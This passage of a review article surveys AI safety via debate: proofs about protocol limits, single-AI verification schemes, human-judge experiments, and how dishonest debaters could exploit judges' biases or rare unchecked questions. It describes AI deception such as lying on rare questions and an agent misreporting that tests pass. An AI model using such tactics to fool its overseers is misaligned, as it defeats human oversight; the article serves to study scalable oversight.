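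Li and colleagues' guarantee is worst-case, so it holds for each question separately. If Alice lies about just one question in a million, each run of the debate on that question still has at least a 1/*ρ*^*d* chance of exposing her. But to catch her, the judge has to run the debate on that question enough times. An AI that lies only on very rare questions might therefore seldom be penalized in training.

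### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without learning more about how human judgement works. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and every claim at the bottom asks people a different question. Any checker that reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − *ε* then needs at least

(1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d*

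answers from the human-judgment oracle. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 95% reliability, this comes to 58 answers. Their own protocol gets there in 191 runs, so there is little left to gain.

The proof treats an honest Bob and the judge as one team and lets them see the entire argument. Whichever answers the team tends to check, there is some set it rarely looks at that would overturn the conclusion if changed. After such a change, the team would nearly always see exactly the same things and give the same verdict, which would now be wrong. The count of answers checked includes those Bob gets by predicting what a person would say, so the limit doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, which asks people very little but makes the AIs do all the work.

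The limit applies because nobody in the debate can see how the oracle arrives at its answers. Overcoming it therefore requires some structure in human judgements that a protocol can use. For example, if a person's answers to some questions reliably constrained their answers to others, a checker could learn more from each answer. Li and colleagues also wonder whether Bob could exploit the fact that Alice's computing power is limited too.

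### Doing without the second AI

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob measures the sensitivity and draws a subclaim at random. A trusted program could do both, so the protocol may not need a second AI. However, a Bob who suspects a particular subclaim can do better by going straight to it than by choosing at random.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that one AI is enough for some of the same problems. They criticise debate for assuming that the two AIs are equally capable, that the rules motivate them properly, and that one of them is truthful. Their own approach mainly requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers it uses are wrong. They think this requirement is natural, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much.

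In their most efficient protocol for this case, the AI carries out the task and records every question that calls for human judgement, along with its predicted answer. It commits to this record with a Merkle tree, the kind of fingerprint Christiano's advisors use to prove what was in a computer's memory. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the task, with these answers, produces the claimed result. The judge picks entries at random and checks them against real human answers.

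Suppose the result can change only if more than 1% of the answers are wrong. Then if the AI's result is false, more than 1% of its recorded answers must be wrong, and 300 random checks will miss every wrong answer less than 5% of the time. The judge needs no more checks for ten million answers than for ten thousand. The cryptography protects only against an AI with a realistic amount of computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against an AI with unlimited computing power, but it needs more checks when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

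In another of their protocols, the judge needs to query the oracle only once. This works if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula in which no term multiplies too many variables together. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at only a small share of points, so a false record will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. Any database can be converted into this form. It's much less clear how to do the same with human judgement, but the result shows how much a checker could gain from structure in the oracle.

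A single AI can't always replace debate. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI protocol works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. The same obstacle stops Bob when 50 of 99 papers support a claim. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness corresponds to a special case of low sensitivity in which Bob gives every answer the same weight. Neither approach covers every case the other does. Chen and colleagues' approach needs the whole computation laid out in advance, while in debate Alice can decide how to split her claims as she goes.

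### Which questions have stable arguments?

The theorems cover cases where a stable argument exists, but they don't show how common those cases are. Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as in much of science and law, are good candidates for stable arguments, but mathematical proofs are poor ones because a single wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the AIs prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

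Barnes admired the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said the protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples, because the honest arguments in those examples were also long and fragile. Barnes would like a protocol that could identify when debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. For instance, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a step in a proof is sound, even though they can't tell which interval contains a factor of a huge number.

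But Barnes also thought the physics debates might have made the problem look worse than it is. The honest debaters could perhaps have built more stable arguments from more independent lines of evidence, and the recipe for obfuscating any claim might not always work. Irving thought most experiments since then had been too weak to detect the problem, so they provide little evidence either way.

Independent evidence may be hard to recognise. Before the correction to the definition of stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. They noted that someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent. Sixty-six papers supporting a claim are much weaker evidence if forty of them reuse one faulty dataset, and a judge who reads them one at a time may not notice.

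Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, proposed a way to test how often stable arguments can be found. The debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge couldn't see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which approach was more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

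For the manager with the new billing system, a lot depends on how the claim is worded. "Most invoices are correct" can be true even if a few subclaims are false, and a handful of random checks will give evidence for or against it. But "No file contains a back door" is false if even one file has one. Asking five people about each file would guard against one of them missing something, but it wouldn't show anyone which file to open.

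## Do debates help human judges find the truth?

In the proofs, human judgement is correct by definition. Real judges skim, misread and have prior opinions, so several research groups have tested how often people pick the right answer after seeing a debate. The early results were discouraging. Later results were mostly positive, but the researchers had also changed what the judge could see.

### Short debates about long stories

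Much of this work uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers chose questions that people tend to answer correctly after reading the story properly but not after skimming it. Someone who has read the story can advise a judge who hasn't.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer to a question about a story or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the full story. Sometimes they saw only the story, sometimes also the quotations from both sides, and sometimes the arguments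 as well. They did best with the quotations and no arguments, and worst with the story alone.

The two arguments didn't respond to each other, which might be why they didn't help. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also saw both rounds of arguments were right 72.2% of the time. Judges could decline to answer, and when wrong answers carried a larger penalty, the figures fell to 66.7% and 64.7%. The arguments made no statistically significant difference in either case. Two people rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing probably doesn't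 explain the result.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In the next experiment, the judge could not read the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could comment or ask questions, then gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue. In consultancy, one person had twice the space and argued for an answer that was right half the time.

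Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater hadn't made good use of the evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Judges were penalized heavily for being confident and wrong, and in consultancy they scored worse on average than if they had said "50–50" at the start and stopped there.

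Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so poorly that judges in consultancies did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). An opponent therefore had few successful lies to expose.

The human result is not very secure. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time. They also calculated the 4% figure as if every session were independent, although the same 19 people took part repeatedly. They say their further checks support the result.

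*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer result with AI debaters. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. A tool checked quotations against the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those that matched. They recruited 30 judges, trained them for several weeks, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts well.

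On 47 new questions, these judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy. The judges gave about two-thirds of their debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

AI judges showed a similar pattern but were less accurate. They were right 48% of the time alone, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. More persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because the extra skill helped the honest side more. This supports the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least for questions that a quotation can settle.

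### Why a hidden text flatters debate

Judges who can't read the story start close to guessing, so almost any information about it will help. In the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges who had five minutes with the story and some well-chosen quotations, but no arguments, were right about 81% of the time when they chose to answer. This is close to the 84% that Michael and colleagues found for judges who heard debates but couldn't read the story. The two experiments used different judges and questions, but those debates may have helped largely by making up for the missing text.

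The verified quotations also gave the honest debater evidence that nobody could dispute. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Removing the quotations made AI judges less accurate, while removing only the arguments made them more accurate. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, people also did best with quotations alone.

Still, the opponent seems to add something beyond the extra evidence. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet judges did worse with consultants. Like the billing agent with its five good refunds, a consultant can quote accurately and still leave out what matters.

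Hiding the text from judges also creates a different kind of capability gap from the one that makes oversight hard. These judges could understand any passage once they saw it, while the manager with the new billing system can open every file but finds many too complicated to follow.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of the science fiction stories had no reason to favour either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used COVID-19, a subject on which people did have views. Half of its 68 judges, selected from 650 people screened, held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held sceptical ones. They assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds with GPT-4o,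 which had reference sources to cite, so they still depended on the AI for some of the evidence.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream beliefs, who improved from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and dropped from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them was not statistically significant.

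The second AI in a debate seems to have helped mainly by protecting judges who were already right. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, debate corrected 43% of initially wrong verdicts and consultancy corrected 42%. But these judges abandoned 36% of their initially right verdicts after consultancy, compared with 13% after debate. When the consultant argued against a right verdict, the judges abandoned it 60% of the time.

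The sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else (about 61%, compared with 64%), so their general views on the pandemic evidently didn't lead to many extra mistakes on these claims. This makes the experiment a weaker test of debate against stubborn false beliefs than it might appear.

A judge may also have an opinion about how reliable the AI is. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that an AI was right most of the time, then let them discuss difficult questions with it. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but no more accurate overall. Averages can easily hide this kind of help. If an AI is right three-quarters of the time, a three-point loss on the questions it gets right cancels a nine-point gain on the questions it gets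 wrong.

### Unfamiliar science with no hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people in which the AIs had no private text. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into such flights but decided they weren't viable.

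Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Judges read the finished debate and couldn't ask questions, although they could in consultancy. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Each judge took part in only one session, unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, who had weeks of practice. The researchers aimed for an even split between judges who began with a true general belief about the topic and those who began with a false one, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

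The accuracy of the 92 judges in the main debate condition improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The accuracy of the 80 judges in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 changed to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. This difference matters because the judges started below 50% accuracy, so even random guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Consultancy corrected a similar share of wrong answers (16 of 39) but overturned 18 of 41 right ones. Rahman and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern.

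The final accuracy of 57.6% is far from reliable. It means 53 right answers out of 92, and random guessing would give a result at least that far from half about 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues also showed debates to people who discussed them afterwards. Including these people gives a firmer estimate, based on 324 people who judged the same pair of statements that their debate was about. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than guessing, but they were still wrong about two times in five.

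The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the headline suggests. Debate produced a significant improvement and consultancy didn't, but this doesn't show that the two differ significantly. In the debate group, 53 of 92 final verdicts were correct, compared with 39 of 80 in the consultancy group (p-value about 0.29). More of the debate group began with a false general belief (49% compared with 40%), but the difference isn't significant even after allowing for this. Debate judges finished 10 to 12 points ahead whether they began with a true or a false belief. The difference in how much each group improved favours debate more strongly (p-value about 0.04 before correcting for the number of tests), but part of it may be due to the debate group's unusually low start.

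Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different pair of statements on the same topic as the debate they had judged. They were right 58.4% of the time, which may mean that what they learned carried over, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

### Voting and discussion

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Carro and colleagues simulated voting by sorting existing answers into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but hadn't voted together. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both methods improved significantly after the debate, but the weighted vote was then right in only two more groups than the simple majority.

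Simple probability predicts a gain of about this size. If each judge is right with probability *p* and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 58.6%, this comes to about 63%. When *p* is below 50%, the result is lower than *p*, so voting makes the group less accurate. Voting therefore can't replace a good debate, which first has to bring the individual judges above 50%. Voting also helps much less when the judges all make the same mistake.

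Confident judges were right more often, so weighting by confidence makes sense. But even judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right only 75% of the time.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one condition, 127 people discussed what they had read in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, and it was 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 54.3% to 57.1%. People became more confident in both conditions.

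### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models that they considered less capable than the debaters. The results varied widely, and only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
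| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

The title of the paper contrasts humans who correct themselves with AIs that don't, but the two had very different room to improve. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could teach them little and might talk them out of something true. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which did worse after debate, remained about 20 points more accurate than the people. (It did worse after consultancy too, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.)

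The small models had a more basic problem, which was that they tended to favor the argument they read first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Llama showed a similar bias, so their losses may be due more to reading order than to debate.

To give the AI judges errors to correct, the researchers instructed them to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while other large models barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to stay true to the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may just have been following the first of these instructions.

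Discussion sometimes made panels of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% because judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In panels of copies that didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it. Discussion improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different invented backgrounds. The researchers varied both the models and the backgrounds, so they can't tell which helped.

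### What the positive experiments have in common

The table shows the main results for human judges. For Rahman et al. and Carro et al., the last column gives accuracy before the debate.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | After debate | After consultancy | Without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Time to read the whole story | 72.2% | Not tested | 74.8% |
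| Michael and colleagues | The story | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 70.1% | 60.0% | 63.2% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | 57.6% | 48.8% | 41.3% |

Debate beat consultancy by about nine or ten points in the four positive experiments, even though the questions and debaters differed greatly. In all four, the judge lacked facts that the debaters could supply, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most in this situation. In the two experiments with null results, the judges could look at the story themselves, and reading the arguments took up some of their limited time.

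The experiments also compared debate with different alternatives. Parrish and colleagues compared it with having no arguments at all, while Michael and colleagues compared it with a single advisor who is wrong half the time. Such an advisor can leave judges worse off than if they had no help, and Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges lost more than seven points this way. Debate could therefore easily be better than the advisor but no better than having no arguments.

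Debate length may also matter, because the positive experiments with AI debaters used three rounds and the null results used one or two, which left less time to answer a misleading claim. The judge's freedom to ask questions is a less likely explanation, since Khan and colleagues' judges did just as well with finished transcripts. No experiment with human judges has varied the hidden text, the number of rounds and the time limit separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

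None of the four positive experiments used the tougher baseline of open consultancy, where the advisor picks its own side. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 88% for people who judged debates. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before it saw any debate. People who accepted these AIs' answers would have done better than people who weighed both sides, provided the AIs reported their answers honestly.

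## Can debaters exploit human judges' biases?

Judges in the experiments so far made plenty of mistakes. How dangerous a mistake is depends on whether a debater can predict it.

Suppose the manager asks eleven colleagues to check the new system's invoices, and each gets 80% right. If their mistakes are random slips, most of them will rarely get the same invoice wrong, so a majority vote will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if all eleven overlook wrong exchange rates, and a fifth of the invoices have one, the majority will be wrong about that entire fifth, even though each colleague is still right 80% of the time. A dishonest AI that detects this pattern can win every debate by steering it to one of those invoices.

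This difference also matters in training. When errors are random, the honest side still wins more often than the dishonest one, so over thousands of debates the rewards favour honesty. But a systematic error rewards the same false argument each time an AI uses it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore focuses on systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions, on the grounds that random errors should average out. It calls for a limit on how far human judgements depart from the truth, and another on how far a model that imitates those judgements departs from them. How low these limits need to be is an open problem.

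*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might exploit a "bug" in the human judge, much as it might exploit one in the software running the debate. A debater could also try bribes or threats. It wouldn't need to be able to carry them out, as long as the judge believed it could.

### Persuasive styles in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether style alone can sway a verdict. The experiment used four short mysteries with known culprits, none involving a serious crime. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each AI described the events, argued its case, and then answered the other side. The AIs could interpret the evidence differently but couldn't invent any. The judges read the debate without seeing the story, and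 earned a bonus for naming the side that accused the real culprit.

Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, making 68 debates in total. In each altered debate, one side used a style designed to exploit a known human bias. The four styles relied on first impressions, length, technical vocabulary and faulty reasoning. The side using the style was right in half of the altered debates and wrong in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

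Each of the 369 people in the final analysis judged one debate. On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but only 72 to 76 people saw each one, and none of the four effects was statistically significant alone. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that these styles work as a group, but it shows very little about which of them matters most.

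The 8.6 points are half the difference between the first speaker's share of verdicts when it used one of the styles (66.9%) and when its opponent did (49.7%). In the ordinary debates, the first speaker won 70.8%, so using a style didn't visibly help it. The styles seem to have helped mainly the second speaker, but this could easily be chance, because only 72 people judged the ordinary debates and there was only one such debate for each story.

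A bigger reservation is that even in the ordinary debates, the judges picked the right suspect only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two. People who can't tell which side has the better evidence have little to go on except style, and the same rhetoric might move them much less if one side could point to a decisive fact. In the refund debate, for example, technical vocabulary probably wouldn't have saved the billing agent once the manager had opened the warehouse slip.

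Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as a bias towards whoever speaks first. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, with the truthful side going first for two stories and second for the other two. The gap could also mean that the stories where it went second were harder.

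### Two choices that favoured the rhetoric

The researchers first showed each altered debate to six AI judges and compared the verdicts with those on the ordinary version. They kept a debate only if at least one AI judge switched to the side using the style and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge. A random sample of long-winded or jargon-filled speeches would probably have a smaller effect.

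This would be a serious flaw in a study of ordinary persuasion, but it matters less here because training also keeps whatever works. Kenton and colleagues found that AIs trained to win do learn their own exploits. Training can also try far more variations than Liu and colleagues did, and could select them using the actual judge's verdicts, so the experiment may understate what a trained debater could do. However, it doesn't show that training would produce these particular styles.

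The second choice makes the result harder to apply to debate. To alter a debate, the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal but left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent was still answering the original version, so it couldn't tell the judge that a technical term in the rewritten one meant nothing or that a conclusion didn't follow.

This kept the comparison controlled, since nothing else in the debate changed. But it also meant that nobody could refute anything new, which removed the main protection that debate is supposed to provide. The experiment therefore measures how much unanswered rhetoric sways people.

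Pointing out the style to judges might help them resist it, but the evidence is weak. Among people who read an altered debate, 30% correctly named the side using the style. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers. However, they were asked about the style after giving their verdicts, and people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. Those who correctly named the side using the style were also only about as accurate about the culprit as the others (52% compared with 51%).

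People weren't good at noticing the styles either. About 55% reported some biased arguing in the altered debates, compared with 49% in the ordinary ones. Judges who see bias in ordinary debates might also believe a dishonest debater that accuses an honest one of using tricks.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, as some researchers have proposed for courts. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, but the difference in accuracy might also be because some stories had better physical evidence than others.

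### Judges who already trust the AI

A judge may already be biased, so a debater doesn't always have to create a bias. The manager has used the billing agent for months and knows that it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied how this kind of trust affects people checking an AI's answers. In two experiments on difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, they found no overall advantage for either protocol they tested.

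In one experiment with 192 people, half read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Those who only questioned the AI were 69% accurate, significantly worse than the AI's own 75%. Those who also read both arguments were 73% accurate. Neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer the AI gave.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious. By the end, they had typically tripled the odds they gave to the AI's answer, while the other group had multiplied theirs by about five. This caution helped when the AI was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, and the cautious group's stated probabilities were less accurate overall.

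Some people found real errors in the AI's answers, but most didn't. Each person faced one question that the AI had initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the AI had switched to the right answer when the person asked. In 40 others, people caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would again have been right 75% of the time.

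Most worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Their explanations suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took this as evidence that the AI was right. But a beginner can easily find nothing in 20 minutes of researching a difficult subject. The guidance wasn't much help, as experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions about the AI's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

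Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes, can make oversight look better than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who got it wrong (5.6). They suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. That strategy does better than either the person or the chatbot alone without anyone catching a mistake, but it stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows.

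None of this tests a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about more elaborate protocols. Debate is meant to fix the problem their freelancers had, because an opponent would be rewarded for finding the contradiction they missed. But a judge who knows which answer the AI normally gives may favour it before the debate begins. Ideally, the judge should start with no opinion and not know which side the AI favours, which is hard to arrange when the manager already has the agent's note that all the tests pass.

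### Letting the challenger change some of the answers

Better instructions might remove some biases, but nobody can list every mistake that people make. In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving published an idea for UK AISI that doesn't need such a list. It assumes only that the mistakes are not too common. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. When they need a human judgement, they ask the human-judgment oracle, which may now be wrong. The protocol adds a few rules:

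1. Everyone assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction *ε* of questions, without knowing which ones.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a fraction *ε* of them.
3. Whenever the debate turns to a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument survives these changes.

Suppose Alice claims that a company resolved most of its 1,000 billing complaints properly. People can judge each complaint, and everyone assumes they misjudge at most 5%, so Bob can change up to 50 answers. Alice still wins if people would say that 700 complaints were resolved properly, because Bob can only reduce this to 650, but she loses if they would say 530, because he can reduce it to 480.

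The rule works because Bob can use his changes to correct people's mistakes. Perhaps 40 of those 530 complaints looked resolved only because the company sent a very polite reply. The true number would then be 490, and Alice's claim would be false. If Bob knows which 40 they are, he marks them and corrects the answers. As long as people's mistakes stay within the limit, a false claim can't win by relying on them.

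But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If all 530 judgements were correct, Alice would be telling the truth and would still lose. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives any set of errors of the permitted size. This is close to requiring arguments to be stable, and Irving wasn't sure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

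In practice, Bob also can't write his rule down, because it has to cover every question that might come up. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it arises. Cliff returns to his saved state after every answer, so he can't adapt his choices to the debate. The judge can test him on randomly drawn questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

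### A small fraction of what?

The 5% error rate in the example applied to the 1,000 complaints, but people's error rate depends on what they are asked. Irving points out that debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that people rarely face. People might get nearly all of these wrong and still get less than 5% of their usual questions wrong.

Suppose people misjudge all 1,000 complaints, but the complaints are a tiny part of everything people judge. If Bob can change up to 5% of the complaints, his 50 changes won't be enough to correct the errors. If he can change up to 5% of all questions, he can change all 1,000 answers about the complaints, and Alice can't win even when people have judged every complaint correctly. A comment under Irving's post made a similar point using an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. The answers that matter for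 one program are a tiny share of all the oracle's answers, so Bob could change every one of them.

Developers can watch the debates to find out which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still be assuming that people are mostly right about those questions.

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose *ε*. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments could verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary judgements gives some idea of the error rate, provided the developers know which questions to sample. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise *ε* until the debates stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

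The first reply gives an estimate of how often people are wrong, but it misses any mistake that the expert team also makes. The second gives the largest error rate that developers can feasibly guard against. If people are wrong more often than that, the guarantee fails, and the debates may not reveal this.

### Juries with different blind spots

Another reply is to change the judge. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, and they call urgently for solutions. Their main suggestion, as Carro and colleagues describe it, is to use a diverse jury. An argument that exploits one juror's bias may fail on a juror with a different background, so a debater would need an argument that fooled most of the jury.

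Suppose each of the eleven invoice checkers is fooled by a fifth of the invoices, and their blind spots are independent. The majority of such a diverse jury would be wrong about only 1.2% of the invoices, compared with 20% if they all had the same blind spots. But a debater that can choose which invoice to argue about will look for one in that 1.2%, and if it finds one, the jury's good average won't matter. Voudouris and colleagues therefore stress how a jury does on the worst claims a debater can reach.

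Real jurors also have blind spots in common. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for how much this reduces the value of a jury. If *K* jurors are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their votes reduces random variation as much as

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent jurors would. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven jurors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of jurors is worth more than two. In the study itself, the best models made mostly the same mistakes. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single judge managed 89.55%.

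Carro and colleagues saw the same problem in panels made up of copies of one AI model. When they instructed most of the copies in some panels to hold the same false belief, a majority vote preserved the error. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven raised accuracy only from 53.8% to 56.3%, which was not statistically significant. They didn't test voting in diverse AI panels, and the study assigned debaters the statements they argued for, so the debaters couldn't search for a claim that would fool every judge.

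Choosing a human jury poses a similar difficulty, because people of different ages, professions and political views may still have the same biases. If most people grow more confident in an AI when they can't find anything against it, as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did, a jury of lawyers, nurses and accountants could share that bias.

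## When does debate help a weaker AI judge?

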